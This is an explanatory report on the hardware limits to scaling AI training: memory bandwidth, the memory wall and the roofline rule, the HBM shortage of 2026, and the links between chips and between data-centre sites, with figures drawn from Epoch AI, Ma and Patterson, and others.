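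If American AI data centres reach 100 gigawatts in 2030 and the country can then add 25 gigawatts a year for them, the rate at which it added gas plants for a decade, their power would grow by 25 per cent in the first year. With chips still becoming 40 per cent more efficient each year, computing capacity would grow about 1.75-fold, roughly half the recent yearly growth at the largest sites. The percentage growth in power would then shrink each year, since 25 gigawatts would be added to a larger total. A developer could keep its largest training run growing faster for a few years by moving chips from experiments and from answering users, until there were no more chips to move.

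## Memory bandwidth as a limit on AI training

A chip can do arithmetic only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers, so chips can sit idle even in a data centre with plenty of electricity. Processor speed has grown faster than memory speed for decades, and engineers have warned since around 1990 that memory would become the main limit on computing. Ordinary AI training uses each number hundreds of times after fetching it, so memory rarely limits its speed. Generating text uses each number only a few times, so memory limits it more, and developers now generate a great deal of text during training. In 2026 they have also struggled to buy enough memory, which is a separate problem from its speed.

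### The memory wall

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, the kind of dynamic memory that Dennard's group worked on. The processor goes to DRAM only when its cache lacks the data it needs, which engineers call a miss. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, a short note from the University of Virginia, started from the average time that one memory access takes:

average time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

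Here p is the share of memory accesses served from the cache. In most programs at least one instruction in five uses memory, so a processor that completes one instruction per clock cycle accesses memory about every five cycles. Once the average access takes longer than five cycles, the processor is always waiting for memory, and a faster processor would not finish the program sooner.

Wulf and McKee chose assumptions that favoured the processor. Their cache was as fast as the processor and missed only on data the program had not used before. They set these unavoidable misses at 1 per cent of accesses and assumed that a miss initially took four times as long as a hit. They also assumed that processors would get 80 per cent faster each year and DRAM 7 per cent. The middle column below shows the resulting penalty for one miss.

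| Year | Cycles for one miss | Average cycles per access |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | about 54 | 1.52 |
| 2005 | about 730 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | about 9,800 | 98.8 |

On these figures, processors would hit the memory wall within a decade. Wulf and McKee added that every forecast in the previous thirty years that performance growth would end had failed, because each made an unstated assumption that later proved false. They thought their own forecast was "probably wrong too".

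### What the forecast missed

Forecasters were right that memory latency would barely improve. *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* (Patterson, 2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth had improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, but latency by a factor of only 4 to 20.

Processors, however, did not keep getting 80 per cent faster each year. A DRAM access takes very roughly 60 to 100 nanoseconds, so a 3.5-gigahertz processor of 2010 lost 200 to 350 cycles on a cache miss, not the 9,800 that the forecast implied. Even if 1 per cent of accesses missed, the average access would take 3 to 4.5 cycles, just short of the wall. The heat problem that stopped clock speeds from rising therefore prevented most of the gap that Wulf and McKee had expected.

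Assuming a fixed miss rate was also a mistake, and Anton Ertl argues in *The Memory Wall Fallacy* that it was the original paper's main error. A program has an unavoidable miss only the first time it touches a piece of memory, however many instructions it later runs on that data. Ertl calculated that all such misses together took at most a few seconds on the machines of the time, which is negligible for a program that runs for hours. Caches also began to fetch more memory at once, from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4, so one miss brought in data that the program would probably need next.

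Caches also grew from kilobytes to megabytes, as HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) pointed out. Designers added prefetching, which loads data before the program needs it, and the multithreading that Gelsinger had urged. Wulf and McKee had fairly described all the remedies they knew of as one-time boosts when dismissing them, but the industry found enough of these to last for decades.

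Memory did limit some programs, as forecast. In *Perspectives on the Memory Wall*, a talk given nine years after the forecast, McKee (2003) showed processors idle 65 per cent of the time on commercial transaction processing and 95 per cent on scientific programs. She still saw no way to replace DRAM, because it was cheaper and alternatives were lacking.

Latency matters less for AI chips because a neural network's calculations follow a largely fixed order, so the chip can request numbers well before it needs them and keep thousands of requests in progress at once. This hides the delay of each request but does not increase the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

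### The roofline rule

A simple rule gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a given piece of work:

speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and bandwidth × operations per byte

The last term is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs for each byte it loads from memory. Engineers call this the roofline rule because a graph of speed against operations per byte rises in a straight line and then flattens, like the edge of a roof.

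An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, a ratio of about 300 operations per byte. In the roofline model, memory bandwidth limits any workload that does fewer operations than this per byte read, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

| Operations per byte | Highest speed of an H100 | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.3% |
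| 30 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10% |
| 300 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 100% |
| 3,000 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 100% |

Large matrix products easily exceed 300 operations per byte. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and the chip has to move 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. At 2 bytes per number, that is n/3 operations per byte, so matrices with 900 rows and columns reach 300. Three of them take up about 5 megabytes, and the H100 has about 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, so it can work through much larger matrices in blocks of this size.

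A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, and they make up nearly all of its parameters. For each token of text during training, the chip multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per weight. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte of weights for each token. To do about 300 operations per byte and avoid waiting on memory, it needs to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the weights. Training texts run to thousands of tokens, and the chip processes all the tokens in a text together, so one text is enough.

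The cache limits this margin. If arithmetic became twice as fast relative to memory, the blocks would have to be twice as wide and would take up four times as much on-chip memory.

### Writing one token at a time

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides the work of answering a user into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training and usually keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. In the decode phase, it writes the answer one token at a time, finishing each one before starting the next, and the chip has to read all the weights at every step.

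A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights from memory, which it must do for every token, so it generates about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99.7 per cent of the time.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured the same effect on an Intel server processor by comparing GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, with BERT-Base, a model of nearly the same size that processes a whole text at once. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took far longer because it had to fetch much more data from memory.

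Operators get around this by processing many conversations in a batch, so that reading the weights once can produce the next token for all of them. For the 70-gigabyte model, a batch of about 300 conversations would keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy if reading the weights were the only load on memory.

For each conversation, the model also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which it reads back at every step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 70 gigabytes of weights leave 10 for caches. If each conversation's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, the chip can serve ten conversations at once. Each step then reads 80 gigabytes, which takes 24 milliseconds, and the chip generates about 420 tokens a second in total. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) argues that models outgrowing the memory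 of a single chip have forced data centres to buy more GPUs.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes a larger model, the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.6. It has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips reads 576 terabytes per second, so it can read all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, memory bandwidth limits the rack's speed until it serves about 870 conversations at once. Beyond that, the limit is how fast the chips can do arithmetic. This assumes that the chips use their idle circuits to process the next prompts while they generate answers.

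When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of a closely related Kimi model, the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also reflects time the chips spent exchanging data with each other.

### How reinforcement learning brings the limit into training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train models that reason at length before answering or carry out long tasks as agents. These models generate a lot of text, so decoding makes up a large part of the training run.

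For the 70-gigabyte model, training on one token takes about six operations per weight, two to process the token and about four to work out how to change the weights. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 1 millisecond of an H100's time. Generating the token in a batch of ten takes 2.4 milliseconds of the chip's time. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the chips spend about 70 per cent of their time generating tokens.

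During reinforcement learning, no user is waiting for the model's answers, so developers can use much larger batches than they could when serving a chatbot, if the key-value caches fit in memory. Long attempts are harder to speed up. At 42 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 40 minutes, and adding chips does not shorten it much because each token depends on the ones before it. A run with 1,000 successive updates that each waited for such an attempt would take nearly four weeks. Developers can shorten the run by overlapping the updates, though some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

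Memory bandwidth limits modern training more than it limited training in 2020, when nearly all the computation went into processing existing text. This limit increases the number of chips and the time needed for a run of a given size. It does not cap the size of a run, because a developer can always use more chips to generate more attempts in parallel.

### Whether memory is still falling behind

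Older trends show memory bandwidth growing more slowly than computing speed. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware tripled every two years while DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years, for total increases of 60,000-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the computing speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

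If arithmetic kept outpacing memory at the rates Gholami and colleagues found, the number of operations needed per byte would grow about 23-fold in a decade. It would rise from 300 for the H100 to about 7,000 in 2032, and the blocks for matrix products would need more than 2 gigabytes of on-chip memory. No ordinary chip has close to that much, so memory bandwidth would limit ordinary training too.

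The latest chips have not followed that trend, mostly because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose stacks sit close enough to the processor to have far more connections than separate memory modules. Ma and Patterson list the maximum figures for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes/s) | Capacity per stack (gigabytes) | Nvidia chip and number of stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
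| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100, 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | Blackwell, 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin, 8 |

Products can run below these maximums. The H100's five stacks could supply 4.1 terabytes per second at full speed, but the chip runs them at 3.35. Rubin's eight stacks can supply 16.4 at the listed speed, four times the H100's maximum. Maximum bandwidth per chip has doubled about every two years since 2022, faster than the old trend. HBM4 achieves this by doubling the number of data connections per stack to 2,048.

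Chips can also be compared by how many tokens each must process per read of a model's weights to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. For each chip, the table uses the shortest number format for which a peak speed is given.

| Chip | Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Tokens per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 3.35 | about 300 |
| Blackwell, GB200 (2024) | 4-bit | 10^16 | 8 | about 310 |
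| Blackwell, GB300 (2025) | 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^16 | 8 | about 470 |

From the H100 to the GB200, memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic throughput. The GB300 has 50 per cent more arithmetic throughput than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, though its memory capacity is about 50 per cent larger.

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has recently grown faster than their computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total grows 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing capacity. Epoch multiplies estimated sales by each chip's specifications, which gives a 90 per cent range of 4.0 to 4.5 for bandwidth's annual growth factor. One reason bandwidth has grown faster is that Nvidia sold many H200s, which combine the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. If both trends hold,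 computing capacity will eventually become the main limit even on generating text.

This is consistent with the older figures, which describe single chips over a longer period. Chip makers divide their budget between arithmetic and memory, and they spent a larger share on memory once customers needed to generate text.

### The memory shortage of 2026

A chip's design determines its memory bandwidth, but the supply of memory depends on how many stacks manufacturers can make in a year. A developer who needs more bandwidth can buy more chips only if there is enough memory to build them.

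Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. TSMC packages it with the processors, placing each processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that this packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that the bottleneck then moved to HBM as packaging became easier to get. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the HBM made in 2025.

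Memory has also become the largest cost in an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, its share of component costs rose from 52 per cent at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025, while the processor's share stayed at about 13 or 14 per cent. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM became much cheaper over roughly the same period.

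Ordinary memory then caught up in price, because the same companies make both kinds and have shifted production towards AI. A basic DRAM chip for laptops reached $27.50 in October 2026, its nineteenth consecutive monthly record (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter rose 369 per cent from a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion. Shipments grew only about 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. HBM prices may rise too, and Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, cites industry sources who expect them to more than double.

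Most forecasts put the end of the shortage at 2028 or later:

- CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants until at least late 2027.
- The market research firm IDC (2026) expects the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in key segments.
- Gartner's Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, forecast that new capacity would not rebalance supply before 2028 and that DRAM would stay tight until 2030.

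New memory plants take at least two years to build and equip, and manufacturers fear building too many. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* attributes this caution to the risk of another collapse once demand cools. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) also raises the possibility of later overcapacity.

So far the memory shortage has hurt buyers of PCs and phones more than AI developers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. AI developers can outbid other buyers for memory. The four largest American designers of AI chips spent roughly $30 billion on HBM in 2025, so a doubled price would have cost them another $30 billion, compared with the hundreds of billions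 that AI companies spend on data centres. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines themselves.

Manufacturers still had ordinary DRAM lines to convert to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counterpoint's figures imply DRAM revenue of about $43 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when HBM sales were perhaps $9 billion a quarter, a fifth of the total. Converting the rest takes time and leaves less memory for everything else, including the ordinary servers that AI data centres need. Memory supply, like electricity supply, may therefore slow the growth of AI computing for several years without setting a ceiling on it.

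### Ways to need less bandwidth

Storing a model's weights at lower precision, in 4 bits rather than 16, cuts the data the chip has to read to a quarter. Gholami and colleagues found that trained models can run at 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, but that going lower is difficult. Training tolerates less rounding and has been hard to do much below 16 bits, although developers now mix 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and have begun to try 4-bit ones. Chips also do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so lower precision speeds up both arithmetic and memory reads and does little to change the balance between them.

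In long conversations, a model can read more data from its key-value cache than from its weights. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6 has a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, so 110 such conversations load as much data per step as all trillion weights. Kimi K2.6 already compresses this cache, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed for attention. Sparse attention reduces the data read further by using only some of the earlier tokens at each step, but it doesn't necessarily reduce storage and may skip a passage that the model needed.

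Mixture-of-experts models split much of the model into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 256 experts. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic, so developers can train much larger models for a modest increase in cost. But it makes the bandwidth problem worse. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chips still have to read nearly all the weights, but they use each weight for fewer tokens. If each token uses one weight in thirty, the batch has to be thirty times as large to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Training batches are large enough for that, but Ma and Patterson list the extra memory and communication as a burden when the model answers users.

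In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its weights from memory once. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of text generation and makes the whole service 1.6 to 2 times as fast. The gain shrinks as batches grow, because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Gholami and colleagues write that a model could run orders of magnitude faster if it fitted entirely in the processor chip's own memory. It would also use less energy, because fetching data from DRAM takes about a hundred times as much as fetching it on the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But chips have too little on-chip memory. Holding a 70-gigabyte model in caches like the H100's would take 1,400 chips. The start-ups Groq and Cerebras built chips that used only on-chip memory, Cerebras by making one chip out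 of a whole wafer. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew both designs, and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, holds much more data than DRAM. A proposed stack of flash chips would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a comparable HBM stack, and match its read speed. It would suit models that are answering users, because their weights stay the same. Training rewrites the weights at every update, which is a problem because flash wears out after a limited number of writes.

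Connections to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) run along the edges of the processor chip. Doubling a chip's area lengthens its edges by only about 40 per cent, which is one reason bandwidth tends to lag behind arithmetic. Stacking the memory directly on the processor, or the processor under the memory, lets the connections use the whole surface. Ma and Patterson expect the simplest version, which puts arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of an HBM stack, to cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three but not to add bandwidth. More ambitious designs would also raise bandwidth.

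Heat is the main obstacle to such stacks, because they have less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which sacrifices little performance when a model is writing text because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Ordinary training needs those circuits at full speed, and each of Rubin's two processor chips already gives off about 900 watts. Stacked memory is therefore likely to help first with generating text during reinforcement learning.

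## Links between chips and between sites as a limit on AI training

Even with enough electricity and memory, a large training run depends on how quickly its chips can exchange results. No single chip can hold a leading model or process its training text in a reasonable time, so developers divide each run among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The links between these chips could limit training by carrying too little data per second or by taking too long to deliver each message. Developers can fix the first problem by buying more links, but money helps much less with the second because no signal travels faster than light.

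In 2024 two groups of researchers estimated that such delays would stop training runs from growing beyond a limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, thousands of times the size of the largest known run. Both estimates depend on how much text a model can usefully learn from at once, and later research suggests that this amount is much larger than the two groups assumed.

### Four ways to split a run

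Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips take a batch of text and work forwards through the model's layers to predict each next token. Then they work backwards to find the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the change to make to every parameter. They make the changes and start on the next batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, set out four ways to share this work:

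- Data parallelism: several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. At the end of the step they add up their gradients, so that every copy makes the same change. Engineers call this adding-up an all-reduce, because all the chips end up with the total.
- Pipeline parallelism: each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the group that holds the next ones.
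- Tensor parallelism: several chips share the matrices of a single layer and combine their partial results after each multiplication.
- Expert parallelism: in a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different experts, and each token's data travels to the chip with the expert it needs.

Their formulas give the traffic for any model. The table is for a model with 100 layers and 80 billion parameters that represents each token internally as a list of 10,000 numbers and is trained on batches of 4 million tokens. In every row, the work is split eight ways.

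| Method | What the chips send | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Each token's list, between groups of layers | 0.6 trillion |
| Data | The gradient for every parameter | 1.1 trillion |
| Expert (for a mixture-of-experts model of the same shape) | Each token's list, at nearly every layer | 7 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results of every multiplication | 112 trillion |

Tensor parallelism moves about a hundred times as much data as data parallelism here, so developers have mostly kept it inside a single server, where the links are fastest. Data parallelism suits the slower links between buildings. Its traffic depends on model size, not batch size, so with a larger batch the chips do more work between exchanges.

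Pipeline parallelism moves the least data but can leave chips idle, because the last group waits at the start for results from the earlier groups, and the first group later waits for the backward pass to reach it. If the developer cuts the batch into m pieces and sends them through N groups in turn, each group is idle for a share (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m) of the time. With 8 groups, that is 64 per cent for 4 pieces and 18 per cent for 32. A schedule published in 2024 removes the idle time if there are at least 2N − 1 pieces, but smaller pieces make each chip read its weights from memory more often for the same amount of text.

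Each method of splitting training across chips becomes less efficient the further developers push it, so the most efficient plan for a very large cluster combines them. For a dense model (one that is not a mixture of experts), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that a cluster with 16 times as many chips should use about twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline groups and four times as many chips per layer.

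### Waiting for the slowest chip

A data-parallel run cannot start its next step until it has the gradients from every copy of the model. The slowest chip or message therefore determines how long each step takes, and one failed chip can stop the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, simulated the effect of failures on clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a chip fails every three and a half minutes in a cluster of 150,000 and every 26 seconds in a cluster of 1.2 million. The table shows the share of a cluster's time spent on useful work.

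| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Run drops the failed chips and continues | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight groups that do not wait for one another | 98% | 88% | 80% |

In announcing *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) compared 88 per cent with 27 per cent. The fairer comparison is with the 58 per cent in the middle row, since Google's Gemini team already uses that method. The table's failure rate is also deliberately high. If each chip failed only once in eight years, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would do as well as the cluster of 150,000 in the table.

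### The latency wall

Adding chips cannot shorten a training step indefinitely, because each layer needs the results of the layer before it. Steps must also run in order, because each needs the parameters that the previous one produced. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI calculated the shortest possible step and the largest run that would fit into nine months, and called this limit the latency wall.

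On an A100 chip, a matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small it is, and an all-reduce among the eight chips of a server takes another 9.2. Each layer of a language model involves four multiplications in a row, and every training step passes through the layer once forwards and once backwards. The minimum time per layer is therefore 8 × 13.7, or about 110 microseconds per step. A very large run would have to spread each layer over many servers, and messages between servers are slower. Epoch AI puts the minimum at about 400 microseconds with 2,000 chips per layer.

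Developers can reduce the number of steps by using larger batches, but only up to a point. A gradient from a sample of text is a noisy estimate of the best change to make, and a larger sample makes it less noisy. Once the estimate is good, more text in the same batch adds little. Researchers at OpenAI described the progress from one step as

progress = maximum / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

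At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so each step uses twice the computation to make a third more progress.

Epoch AI assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, which people outside OpenAI have guessed was the largest used for GPT-4. It set the amount of text by the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, which says that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of computation. At 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that can be trained in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. It needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or 233 million batches, which leaves a tenth of a second for each batch. At six operations per parameter for every token, the run takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP. At 400 microseconds per layer, the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

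Epoch AI estimated a cap of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP on the hardware of the time, assuming that batches can grow somewhat with the model. If the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, in line with the trend, and grows fourfold a year, it will reach the bottom of that range in 2032 and the top in 2035. Text may run short first, because the 1.4 × 10^16 tokens in the example are close to the top of Epoch AI's range for all the text, images and video that developers could train on by 2030.

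### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also asked when chips would start losing time waiting for data from other chips, which happens well before delays stop growth. They wrote a simulator that tries every combination of the four methods and picks the fastest for a three-month run. They considered training inefficient once chips in the cluster achieve less than 80 per cent of what one chip can sustain alone.

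| Hardware | Largest efficient run, dense model (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 10^29 |
| H100, every link as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

The H100 does no better than the older A100 because an H100 server does three times as much arithmetic as an A100 server but has only twice the network bandwidth. Faster links and shorter delays each help by a factor of 5 to 20 on their own, but together they help by more than 2,000, because fixing one bottleneck leaves the other as the limit.

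A cluster can still grow past its efficient size. When bandwidth is the limit, efficiency typically falls with the fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about 5.6 times as much work. Once delay is the limit, extra chips add nothing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put that absolute limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, inside Epoch AI's range. The two figures rest on widely different assumptions that happen to offset one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

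| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI's simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens |
| Layers | 100 | about 830 |
| Minimum time per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds |
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
| Largest possible run | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 6 × 10^31 FLOP |

Epoch AI also took the 4.5-microsecond figure from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurements. In both calculations, the cap grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the number of layers, so a tenfold error in either changes the cap by a factor of 100.

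### A run across the United States

Developers who lack enough power at one site can spread a training run over several, but the distance between sites adds delay. Epoch AI considered data centres on a fibre loop of 11,000 km, a pessimistic length for the United States. Light in fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so one lap takes 55 milliseconds. Adding up the gradients and distributing the total takes two laps, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates, which at 60 million tokens each is enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Distance alone is therefore not much of an obstacle.

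Bandwidth was a tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion parameters has a gradient of 16 trillion numbers. If each number takes 8 bits and the gradient makes two trips through one switch of 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s), the transfer takes about 5 seconds. A 300-day run has time for about 5 million updates, which caps it at 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

The general rule behind this figure is short. The total traffic is the number of updates times the size of the model, and the number of updates is the number of tokens divided by the batch size. For a dense model, tokens times parameters is always a sixth of the run's FLOP. Therefore

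largest run = 6 × batch size × duration × bandwidth / bits sent per parameter

With Epoch AI's values, the cap is 6 × (6 × 10^7) × (2.6 × 10^7 seconds) × (5.12 × 10^13) / 16, or 3 × 10^28 FLOP. It rises in proportion to the bandwidth, which a developer can increase by using more switches and fibre. Epoch AI expected 4 to 20 petabits per second (Pb/s, thousands of Tb/s) between sites by 2030, from 8 to 32 better switches on each link, and put the cap at 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The same formula gives 2 × 10^30 at 4 Pb/s, so the low end of Epoch AI's range probably also reflects shorter runs. Even this low end exceeds the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that the growth trend reaches in 2030.

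### Faster links since 2024

Nvidia now connects 72 chips in a rack as tightly as it used to connect 8 in a server. Each Blackwell chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the rest of its rack, about 18 times the capacity of its connection outside the rack. This gives developers much more room for tensor parallelism but does less to reduce delay. In Epoch AI's formula, replacing servers of 8 chips with racks of 72 cuts the minimum delay for a layer spread over 2,000 chips from about 400 microseconds to about 330.

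Google links up to 9,216 of its TPUs through optical switches, which redirect the light itself with tiny mirrors. Ordinary switches convert the light to an electrical signal and back, which Epoch AI estimates takes about 28 microseconds in the switches used on long-distance links.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings using data parallelism, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested the same method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Because the sites still combine their gradients at every step, this method should produce the same model as training at a single site, but it takes longer. SemiAnalysis expected four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, up to about 50 miles apart, to form one gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

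Smaller companies can now buy high-bandwidth links between data centres. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined data centres over 83 km of fibre at 136 Tb/s, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light in fibre needs 0.83 milliseconds for that round trip, so almost none of the delay can be removed. Telecompaper's *DriveNets partners WhiteFiber to deploy logical AI supercluster* reports that DriveNets, which supplied the network, calls the result the first commercial cluster of its kind. WEKA and DriveNets both sold equipment for the cluster, and the bandwidth and delay do not measure how well a large model trains on it.

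Suppliers expect more demand for links between sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) lists Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks that span regions. Marvell planned to have samples of optical links for distances of thousands of kilometres by the end of 2026, according to *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026).

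### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* set out a design for a training run that uses 10 gigawatts, more than any single American power plant can supply. The design places data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them with 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell chips. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4.

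The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from the results of Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. At that size, the run needs only 1.8 million updates, and the chips have 4.8 seconds for each.

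Each update has to cross a ring of links that carry 6 Pb/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Sending the update's 72 trillion numbers takes about 190 milliseconds and the distance adds 24 milliseconds, about 220 in total. Even if the chips were idle during that time, the run would take less than 5 per cent longer.

The network would cost about $410 million, mostly for burying the fibre, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and another $150 billion for the racks of chips.

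The result depends heavily on the batch size. DeepSeek's V3 trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the 10-gigawatt run would need 32 million updates of 0.27 seconds each, so exchanges of 220 milliseconds could make it about 80 per cent longer. Faster links would help, but the racks at the smallest site have outside connections of only 44 Pb/s in total, and the two links to its neighbours already use 12 Pb/s of that. Software that keeps the chips busy during an exchange would reduce the delay.

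Epoch AI expects developers to prefer one large campus as long as they can power it, because long links between sites add points of failure and building them takes permits from many states. It thinks developers will split clusters above about 10 gigawatts across several sites.

### Synchronising rarely

A developer can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change in its parameters. The sites average these changes and treat the average as one large gradient. If they do this every 100 steps, they send about a hundredth of the data they would send by exchanging updates at every step.

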